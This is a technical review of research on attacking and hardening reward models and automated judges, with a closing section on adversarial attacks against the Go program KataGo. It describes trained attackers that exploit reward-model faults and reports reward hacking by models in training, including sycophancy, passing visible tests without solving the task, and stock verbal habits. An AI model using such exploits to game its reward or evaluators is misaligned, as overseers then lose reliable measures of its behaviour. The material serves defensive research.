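Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for the weight $\lambda$. At 10, a one-point drop in the second model's score raises the attacker's reward as much as a ten-point rise in the target's. Training therefore rewards the attacker mainly for answers that the second model scores very low and the target scores above average. Under their strictest criterion, removing the unequal weights cut attack success from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

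### One round with invented scores

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Let $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and $T(x) = 0.2$, and suppose that $R_1 - 10R_2$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 9 across the chat model's ordinary answers. The attacker might try these four:

| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - 10R_2$ | Attacker's reward | Standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
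| Clear and correct | 0.9 | 0.8 | −7.1 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Good opening, then gibberish | 1.1 | −2.0 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 2.3 |
| Gibberish throughout | −1.0 | −2.0 | 19.0 | −26.0 | 2.1 |
| Confident but false | 1.4 | 1.2 | −10.6 | −10.6 | −1.2 |

A filter keeps an answer only if the target scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. Here only the answer with the good opening passes. The two models' scores also differ on the answer that is gibberish throughout, but the target scores it below the threshold.

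The answer that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, such as the correct one here. The target wrongly ranks the preferred answer (0.9) below the rejected one (1.1), which gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(-0.2) = 0.80$. A new model that scored the two answers at 0.9 and −1.5 would have a loss of 0.09. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train the attacker against the new model.

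No person checks the new labels, so the method relies on the attack working often enough that nearly every answer labeled as rejected really is the worse one.

### Attack success

The first tests were synthetic, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. It labelled the training data for two 8-billion-parameter reward models and later measured the true quality of the attacker's answers. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts, counting the best of four attempts on each. On training prompts it succeeded 99.3% of the time. Under a stricter criterion, which required an above-average score from the target and a true quality far below that of ordinary answers, the training-prompt rate was 92.9%. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of the test prompts and never met the stricter criterion.

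Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. For each model, four annotators compared 50 of the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced each answer. Two language models made similar comparisons on 128 prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that each confirmed as successful.

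| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's summary gives success rates above 80%, which slightly overstates the result for the 340B model, though with 50 answers the difference is well within sampling error. Each model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation.

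As the 24% in the table shows, a developer who relied on Llama 405B's automatic check alone would have missed most of the 70B model's failures. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models underestimate the attack because the same answers can fool them too.

### Does disagreement reveal bad answers?

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in the synthetic setting, where they had the true scores. On the chat model's ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so disagreement was nearly useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers, where disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality.

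Part of this contrast is expected, because the attacker is trained to produce extreme disagreement and correlations tend to be stronger over a wider range. But the result supports using disagreement only to flag extreme cases, as the filter does. Some earlier defences instead subtract a penalty for disagreement from every reward during training, and on ordinary answers that penalty would be mostly noise.

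### What the retrained model gains

Bukharin and colleagues retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models, much smaller than the three leading ones, and used them to train chat models of the same size. With real preference data, the chat models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model (three times, according to the paper's introduction). The conventional run peaked after about 80 steps, so the gain was one or two hundred extra steps.

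In the synthetic setting, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality reached during training. Its main benefit was that quality did not collapse afterwards. Ordinary accuracy did not fall either, with a RewardBench score of 84.0% against 83.3% for conventional training. RRM, a simpler method that adds pairs made from answers to unrelated prompts, was also strongly competitive, but its training runs were less stable.

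Three models measured quality in the real-data runs. The attacker had fooled one of them, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, in 83% of cases, so that model's scores are weak evidence on their own. Scores from the other two, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also favoured Adv-RM.

Training the reward model on more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final chat model worse, probably because the attacker's answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. Each round of Adv-RM also adds 192 GPU-hours to train the attacker and 32 to train the new reward model, so two rounds triple the total compute from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

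### The stopping rule

Bukharin and colleagues stop after two rounds because their attack no longer works by then. Its failure shows only that the final model resists this attacker at this budget.

A search may fail because the reward model has fewer faults. The attacker may also be too weak to find the remaining ones, since it starts from the same small chat model and trains for about as long each time. Or the two reward models may have come to agree with each other. If the second model also learns from the new pairs, the difference that the attacker depends on will shrink, even on answers that both models score wrongly.

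Other searches can find faults that Adv-RM's attacker misses. That attacker writes more or less readable text, whereas *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to search outside natural language. A top-ranked reward model scored at least 97.6% of its outputs above GPT-5's answers, though that model had not had Adv-RM training. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to guide the generation of examples on which it fails, then retrains it with about 5% more examples. The paper disclaims universal robustness because no such search can be expected to generate every failure.

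Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what happens after retraining, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write counselling replies and short stories. Guided only by a reward model, it began to start about 60% of its counselling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt. They then retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found. In the next training run, the language model still exploited the reward model, mostly in new ways.

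The paper's own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from the reward. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and may add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by half a point. By the end of training, the counselling score on an outside benchmark was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, and the writing score was 60.8 with them and 56.0 without.

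These examples came from observed habits rather than a trained attacker, so this was not a test of Adv-RM. Still, the result suggests that two rounds of repair may not be enough. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where over-optimisation tended to decrease as they repeatedly retrained reward models. However, each of their rounds added new preference feedback on the current model's answers. Adv-RM gets no such feedback, and its labels come from the reward models themselves.

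### Faults that both reward models share

The confident but false answer in the worked example scores well on both reward models, so the filter discards it. To see why this is a general problem, split each model's score into three parts:

$$R_j = q + c + u_j$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $c$ is an error that both models make and $u_j$ is an error particular to model $j$. In a plain difference, $R_1 - R_2 = u_1 - u_2$, the shared error cancels. Adv-RM's weighted difference is

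$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = (1 - \lambda)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

With $\lambda = 10$, a shared error that raises both scores by one point lowers the attacker's reward by nine. The attacker learns to avoid shared errors, so training can end without fixing any of them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone, including a better measure of disagreement, can identify an error that all the judges share. Suppose some answers have true quality $q$ and the shared error adds $c$ to their scores. If their quality were higher by $h$ and the shared error lower by $h$, every judge would give the same scores, since $(q + h) + (c - h) = q + c$. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

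Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that every reward model overrates. In their synthetic setting, the two reward models had the same base model and training data, and differed only in the random seed that set the data order. The two models probably shared many faults, but the attacker still found plenty that only one of them had. A second model from a different family should share fewer faults, though Kohli's results with nine judges suggest that changing the family removes only some of the overlap.

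### Training the judge and attacker together

Adv-RM trains its attacker and its reward model in turn, each to completion. More recent methods alternate in much smaller steps, so that neither the attacker nor the reward model becomes much stronger than the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies this to judges that check each step of a mathematical solution. A generator takes a correct step and tries to corrupt it in a way that the judge will accept. It earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the judge catches the error and −1 if the step is still correct. Training alternates between the two models, with five updates each. Half of the judge's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the judge still catches old attacks.

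A program checks whether a step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. This provides the outside information that Adv-RM lacks, but only for tasks that have a reference solution. The program is also imperfect because it relies on measures such as text similarity and matching numbers.

Juneja and colleagues tested the judge by using it to guide other models through mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing trained judge, although a simple average of their published benchmark scores gives about 2.3. They also compared its verdicts with human labels and used it as the reward in a training run, which reached 86.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using the competing judge. None of these tests used a new attacker. The judge still accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold, and Juneja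 and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier, the Auditor, to detect answers that exploit it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. A second model, the Hacker, earns reward for high scores that the Auditor fails to flag. After a 200-step warm-up, the Auditor learns only while the Hacker is succeeding, and it keeps training on up to 1,000 old attacks that were hard for it to detect.

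The finished Auditor then scales the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers with similarly high scores, $A$ averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with their own runs of Adv-RM. They measured sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), answer length, and code gaming (passing visible tests without solving the task). The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better in every column.

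| Training method | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM reduced the problem considerably, but much less than the Auditor did. Beigi and colleagues blame faults that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. The fourth row suggests that these shared faults explain only part of the gap. Retraining on the Hacker's answers, which don't depend on disagreement between the reward models, improved on Adv-RM by four or five percentage points for sycophancy and code gaming. Most of the remaining gain came from using the Auditor.

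Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a model in training can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor's weights are also frozen at this stage, so it is a fixed target too. The model in training had some incentive to fool the Auditor, since doing so raised the reward, but it was not a dedicated attacker, and they describe the pressure as milder than the Hacker's. They report no run in which a new Hacker was trained against the finished Auditor.

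*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loop without training any weights. Its judge scores answers against a written list of criteria. An attacking model writes a poor answer that satisfies the whole list, a separate judge confirms the defect, and a repairing model revises the criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three in a row produce no accepted revision, so here too the process can end because the attacking model can't find new ways to exploit the criteria.

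The revised criteria were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better of two answers, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. When Yang and colleagues removed the adversarial objective but still generated answers to test the criteria, accuracy was 72.8%, so the attacks themselves contributed to the gain. Models trained with the revised criteria also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results measure performance in ordinary use and don't show whether the criteria would resist a new attacker.

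A judge can also learn alongside the model it trains, with no separate attacker. In *Cooper* (2025), a fixed reward model gave rewards close to the maximum after about 120 steps, while the trained model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model kept updating, accuracy ended at 58.05%. This is evidence that regular updates can prevent a collapse, but it applies only to judges that keep being updated.

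An earlier project did test with a different attacker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier over several rounds against a "sneaky" model that wrote convincing wrong solutions to problems with checkable answers. They also trained sneaky models with another reward formula, which penalised any correct solution by a fixed amount. This penalty made the models less useful for training the verifier, but the researchers used them as a strong attack on the verifier from the main runs. An attacker with a different objective can find faults that the original attacker was not trained to find.

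## Whether training against one kind of attack protects against others

A reward model that withstands Adv-RM's learned attacker may still be weak against other kinds of attack. Researchers use the term "transfer" for protection that carries over from one kind of attack to another. A judge in public use needs transfer because attackers can choose methods the developer never trained it against.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether protection against one family of attack transfers to others in three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query in a large collection; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models. They trained versions of each model against one family at a time and tested every version against all the families. Their reward model,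 built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, is the closest of the three to a judge.

### Four families of attack

The reward model faced four families:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace word-pieces with others that should raise the score, which the attacker estimates from the model's weights.
- Plausible word swaps take their replacements from a second language model that predicts missing words, so the new words tend to fit the context.
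- Inserted sentences add an unrelated sentence to the answer.

The first three use the same search. At each step it keeps 16 versions of the text, makes 16 variants of each, scores all 256 and continues from the best. It runs for up to 512 steps, so one attack can score about 131,000 variants. The attacker edits an answer that people rejected and succeeds if it scores higher than the answer they preferred. Tamber and colleagues attacked three rejected answers for each of 100 prompts, after removing every prompt on which any of the models already ranked a rejected answer too high. Each attack therefore had to overturn a correct ranking.

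The test with inserted sentences measured a milder failure than the other three tests. It added a sentence to the preferred answer and counted any rise in that answer's score as a successful attack, even though the ranking stayed correct. So its success rates are not comparable with those of the other tests.

### Penalising undeserved gains

For edits, swaps and inserted sentences, the training rests on a simple rule: a meaningless change should never raise the score. Each training answer $y$ gets an altered copy $y'$, and the loss has an extra term:

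$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + w \, \max\big(0,\; R_\theta(x, y') - R_\theta(x, y)\big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 1.2 and the copy scores 1.7, the penalty is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ before weighting. If the copy scores 0.9, there is no penalty. Unlike Adv-RM, this method does not need a second reward model to label bad answers. But each copy contains only one change, while the attacks in the test can accumulate hundreds of changes.

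Another method perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent word-pieces inside the model. Training starts from a small random shift $\delta$, takes one step in the direction that increases the loss most, and keeps the result within a radius $\epsilon$. It then minimises the loss on both the original and the shifted vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(e) + \mathcal{L}(e + \delta), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

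This avoids a search over words, which makes it fast, but the shifted vectors usually correspond to no real text.

Tamber and colleagues also trained models to give paraphrases the same score as the original. This helped little, so they left it out of their combined training. The combined training perturbs embeddings throughout and also alters each answer using one of the other three methods, chosen at random.

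### What carried over

The table gives attack success against the reward model at medium training strength. The average number of search steps is in brackets.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
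| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training did best or tied for best on three of the four attack families, but it included examples of all three. Plausible word swaps are the only family that none of the training covered, so they are the fairest test of whether protection transfers. Their success rate fell only slightly, from 99.3% to 97.0%.

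Some of those attacks may have succeeded partly because the edits improved the answer. In one example from the paper, the rejected answer explains how to build a tool that generates racial slurs. After 195 plausible swaps, its last steps tell the reader to make the tool almost useless and warn that such content is illegal. The edited answer is still worse than the refusal it outscored, but it should score somewhat higher than the original because it is less harmful. Tamber and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited answers, so the share of successes that involved such improvements is unknown.

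Training against one family of attacks can also make another more effective. Inserted sentences raised passages' scores slightly more often in rerankers trained on simple edits than in those without adversarial training (23.0% against 21.1%). Simple edits succeeded slightly more often against rerankers trained on inserted sentences than against those without adversarial training (96.2% against 94.2%), and took fewer steps. In the reward models, the strongest training on perturbed embeddings raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 4.01%. Adversarial training for language models usually uses perturbed embeddings or gradient-guided swaps, so these gaps probably affect many existing defences.

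Training strength may matter more than mixing methods. At its highest strength, training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut attack success to 30.3% for simple edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for plausible swaps. All three rates are lower than the combined model's, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. It did worse than the combined model only on inserted sentences, where attacks succeeded 1.04% of the time. However, the combined model used medium settings, and the published attack results do not include its stronger version.

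An attacker who knows these numbers will choose the family that works best. If $\text{ASR}_f$ is the success rate of family $f$, the rate that matters for security is at least the highest of them:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} \ge \max_f \, \text{ASR}_f$$

For the combined reward model, this fell from 99.3% to 97.0%. The average over the three searched families fell much further, from 96.0% to 74.8%, but an average applies to an attacker who picks a method at random.

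### Attacks that still succeed but cost more

Success rates don't show the full benefit. Simple edits still beat the combined model most of the time, but the average number of steps rose from 97.9 to 276. These averages include failed attacks. A table caption describes them as the number of steps for a successful attack, but according to the methods section, which explains how the researchers recorded the data, a failed attack counts as 512 steps.

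It is possible to take them out again. If $p$ is the success rate and $m$ the reported average, the average for successful attacks is

$$s = \frac{m - 512\,(1 - p)}{p}$$

For simple edits, this gives about 68 steps before training and 135 after, so a successful attack took about twice as many steps, whereas the raw average nearly tripled. Successful gradient-guided attacks went from about 73 steps to 141, and plausible swaps from 45 to 70. The corrected figures are also biased, because they leave out the answers that became too hard to attack. The raw averages understate the difficulty of those answers too, since some would need far more than 512 steps.

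Whether doubling the work deters attackers depends on their access to the judge. An attack of 135 steps, at 256 scorings per step, needs about 35,000 scorings. Submitting that many attempts to a commercial judge would be expensive and conspicuous, but an attacker with a copy of the weights could run them with little trouble. Tamber and colleagues report that the full gradient-guided test took about 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor per reward model, which is about five minutes for each of the 300 answers attacked.

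### How a small budget flatters a defence

Let $T$ be the number of steps an attack needs on a given answer. A test that stops after $B$ steps measures

$$\text{ASR}(B) = \Pr(T \le B)$$

Suppose training doubles the number of steps an attack needs to succeed on each answer, from 100 to 200. A tester who stops every attack at 150 steps sees the success rate drop from 100% to zero and may conclude that the defence is perfect, while a tester who stops at 300 sees no change.

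Tamber and colleagues demonstrated this effect on a retriever trained heavily against simple edits. A search limited to 128 steps and 64 variants per step succeeded 72.2% of the time against the original model and 9.3% against the trained one. With 512 steps and 256 variants per step, the success rates were 99.7% and 78.0%. The larger search can score 16 times as many texts, a modest advantage for an attacker who rents computing power. Training reduced the success rate by 87% against the smaller search but only 22% against the larger one, so a developer who ran only the smaller test would have overestimated the protection.

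Researchers have tested many published defences only against small searches for attacks, so the low attack success rates may mainly show that attacks take longer to find. Reporting success rates across the full range of search sizes would show whether a defence stops attacks or only delays them.

### Ordinary accuracy and reward hacking

Combined training slightly lowered the 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on two tests of human preference, from 63.3% to 62.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 67.8%.

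Tamber and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter reward models to train chat models by reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash compared the chat models' answers to 1,774 prompts. It chose those from the model trained with the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and those from the model trained with the ordinary one in 42.6%, with the rest tied. Doubling the penalty for drifting away from the starting model widened the gap to 46.1% against 39.9%. On a scale from −2 to 2, the combined reward model's average advantage was 0.07 with the original penalty and 0.10 with the doubled one. These differences are statistically significant but small.

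Part of the gain could come from the combined reward model's higher accuracy. However, a version trained at high strength was only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary model and produced equally good chat models, so robustness probably contributed. The chat models trained with the combined rewards also drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking, but the experiment did not count hacked answers.

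A model in training mostly writes fluent text and is unlikely to produce hundreds of misspellings by chance. Resistance to character edits may therefore matter less here than resistance to plausible wording, which combined training improved least.

### HARVE, which edits the reward head

A developer can also repair a reward model without retraining it. The method of Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, changes only the reward head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score. For a state $h$, the score is

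$$R(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$$

where the vector $w$ is the reward head. If manipulated answers shift $h$ in a consistent direction, the developer can make $w$ ignore that direction.

Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a test set of 1,203 pairs of good and manipulated answers, covering 13 patterns of manipulation. Eight patterns concern law, policy and compliance, such as citing invented cases, leaving out part of a legal test or removing appropriate caveats. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single fault while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The other five patterns come from an existing test and include fluent answers to a different question. Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall, but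 one of them did so in only 21.4% of pairs where the manipulated answer had its caveats removed.

The repair has three steps:

1. For each reward model, choose the three or four legal patterns on which it does worst.
2. For each pattern, take the pairs that fool the model and average the shift in $h$ from the good answer to the manipulated one. This gives a direction $v_k$.
3. Remove these directions from the reward head:

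$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

$P$ is the projection onto the space that the directions span, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Since $P v_k = v_k$, the new head responds to a shift along $v_k$ as follows:

$$w_{\text{new}}^\top v_k = (1 - \alpha)\, w^\top v_k$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the shift has no effect on the score. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so their edited models penalize what they used to reward. An attacker who knows this could try moving an answer in the opposite direction, for example by adding needless caveats. Liu and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers.

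HARVE improved all eight models on the patterns chosen for repair. The reported average gain is 21.1 percentage points over the original models and 13.7 over fine-tuning, although the published results for each model average to 24.0 and 16.6. The paper's main claim, that HARVE beats fine-tuning, relies on a comparison with a weak baseline. The fine-tuning runs used at most 942 training pairs, of which 157 showed manipulated answers, spread over all eight legal patterns.

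The result does not hold for all 13 patterns. On the patterns that HARVE did not target, fine-tuning did better for five of the eight models. HARVE made three models worse on these patterns, although the paper claims that all eight improved. This comparison favours fine-tuning, which used examples of some of those patterns. Neither method used examples of the five general patterns, so they are a fairer test of transfer. Among these, HARVE gained an average of 5.7 points on answers to the wrong question, and fine-tuning gained about 3. On polished answers with errors, HARVE lost 1.1 points and fine-tuning gained 1.2.

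This uneven transfer makes sense because the edit removes at most four directions from a space with between 1,024 and 6,144 dimensions. It can help with an unseen pattern only where that pattern overlaps with a removed direction. HARVE takes little enough compute that a developer can repeat it whenever a new pattern appears, but it needs access to the weights and a reward head of this kind, so it doesn't work on judges that write their verdicts in words. Liu and colleagues tested it only on fixed pairs and never used an edited model to train another.

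### Would broader training data close the gaps?

Several results support a modest version of the idea that these defences were trained on too few kinds of attack, and that a large and varied enough training set would cover the rest.

Training on more varied attacks protects against unseen ones better than training on a larger number. Li, Wu and Liu trained Omni-Judge, which judges mathematical answers, on attack strings chosen evenly across nine mechanisms, and this cut false positives on unseen strings to 10.0%. Choosing strings from the same pool without regard to mechanism left them at 32.3%. *CHASE* (2026) found a similar difference in chat models that must refuse harmful requests. Training on attacks from one published method reduced the success of other methods by 28.6% on average, while training on attacks from a model that had learned to vary them reduced it by 43.2%.

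Even training on ordinary preference data can improve robustness. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, had no known adversarial training. When Tamber and colleagues attacked its 3-billion-parameter version, simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time and plausible swaps 89.7%, both lower than for their own combined model. But this robustness was not consistent across model sizes, since simple edits succeeded 84.0% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version.

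In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of extra data from that of targeted data. They trained a model to describe what a reward model favours, wrote those features into rejected answers and used the results as new training pairs. A control group of reward models received the same number of ordinary pairs instead. On RewardHackBench, the ordinary pairs produced 60% to 71% of the overall improvement achieved with the targeted pairs, but they made all three reward models 2 to 5 points worse at resisting answers that flatter the user or mishandle caveats.

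Training against one attack may not protect against another when the two require opposite corrections. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), training chat models on attempts to extract harmful content also cut a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42, because in both cases the model had to resist a confident but misleading prompt. Where two threats required opposite behaviour, training on one could make the other worse. Two patterns in RewardHackBench may conflict in this way. One replaces the answer with legal disclaimers, and the other removes caveats that the answer needs. One reward model chose the good answer in 98.6% of the disclaimer cases but only 21.4% of the missing-caveat cases. Training it on more examples against disclaimers could easily make it worse on missing caveats, unless it also learns when a caveat is needed.

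Protection also tends not to extend from one kind of attack to another. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested a small model that chooses among fixed options in a single pass. It is not a language-model judge, but it also has to handle hostile text. Khan and P trained it on four families of attack and kept others for testing. The attack success rate fell from 33% to 3% for unseen attacks that use sentences, but only from 25% to 20% for unseen character edits, even though the training had included some character edits.

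Even the 3% may not hold for an attacker with several attempts. Khan and P gave the attacker 34 unseen strings for each item. A typical string succeeded on 5% of items, but at least one of the 34 succeeded on 58%. If the strings had worked independently, the figure would have been even higher:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{34} \approx 83\%$$

The strings often fooled the model on the same items, which kept the total down. The items were synthetic and the strings handwritten, so the exact rates may differ on other systems. But there too, a low average success rate gives little protection when attempts are easy to repeat and the attacker needs only one to work.

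Baldo and colleagues ran the closest test of retraining a reward model against discovered exploits during reinforcement learning. They added 15,000 training pairs showing those exploits to about 30,000 original pairs. The retrained model was still exploited, but mostly in new ways. The old and new models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so that test did not reveal either model's faults.

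## Defences attacked again after they were repaired

Baldo and colleagues repaired their reward model once and then trained against it once more. Durable robustness depends on what happens over many such rounds, and no published study appears to have followed a language-model judge through that many. Li, Wu and Liu come closest, having fine-tuned two judges on strings from their first search and then searched again. The retrained Omni-Judge had a false positive rate of 12.3% on strings newly found on other models if its training examples were balanced across mechanisms, and 31% if they were not.

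A search against the retrained judges found no successful attacks. This is weak evidence that Omni-Judge had become robust, because a similar search before the balanced training had found only 35 genuine attack strings, each of which worked on a single question. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-30B, which had failed on every question before retraining. Li, Wu and Liu ran no further rounds.

Longer histories exist for Go programs, for Google's Gemini models and for the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude. They help to separate repairs that only block known attacks from repairs that make any successful attack more expensive. Let $C_p(\theta)$ be the smallest budget at which an attacker succeeds at rate $p$ against a system with weights $\theta$:

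$$C_p(\theta) = \min\{B : \text{ASR}(\theta, B) \ge p\}$$

If a repair only blocks known attacks, the old attacks fail but $C_p$ hardly changes, because a new attack takes about as much effort to find as the old one did. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) uses a similar measure, the computing power needed to train a winning opponent. An experiment can only give an upper bound on this amount, since someone may later find a method that needs less.

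### Go programs and their new opponents

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and normally plays far above human level. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat that opponent. Their "cyclic" attack lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. People who know about the attack can easily stop it.

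Go should be a favourable setting for a defence. The rules determine who wins, so games cannot be mislabelled, and they limit the legal moves at each turn. A Go program's only purpose is to beat opponents, so robustness need not conflict with ordinary strength. In experiments by Tseng and colleagues, each attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of the program. Attackers could run the program's network on any position but could not see its weights.

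KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting some training games from positions that show the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and a few tenths of a per cent later. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the program and training the attacker. The program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness.

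The table shows how each program did against attackers trained to beat it. Search is the number of steps the program uses to explore continuations before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the program's.

| Program | Attacker | Search per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | First cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
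| After 5 months of attack positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| After 1 year | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| After 1 year | Non-cyclic attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After 1.4 years | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After 1.4 years | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
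| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last compute figure is so high because the transformer had little training of its own.

Training on attack positions mostly blocked known attacks. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December 2023 program. Tseng and colleagues then beat the May 2024 version with another cyclic attack that used a larger, oblong ring. The new attacker took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of these had gone into the May 2023 attacker it was built from, so anyone who had kept that attacker needed only 293 more. The repair still helped somewhat, since the new attacker won less often than the first one had in 2022.

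The nine rounds of repair helped more, but only when the program searched deeply. To test the final version, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker from an early checkpoint, without access to the intermediate versions. After about 500 GPU-days, it was winning over 60% of games when the program used 256 search steps, sooner than the first attacker had managed against the unrepaired program. At 4,096 steps it stalled at 4%, whereas the first attacker had quickly learned to win at that depth. The repair also weakened ordinary play, as the unrepaired program beat the repaired one in 66% of games.

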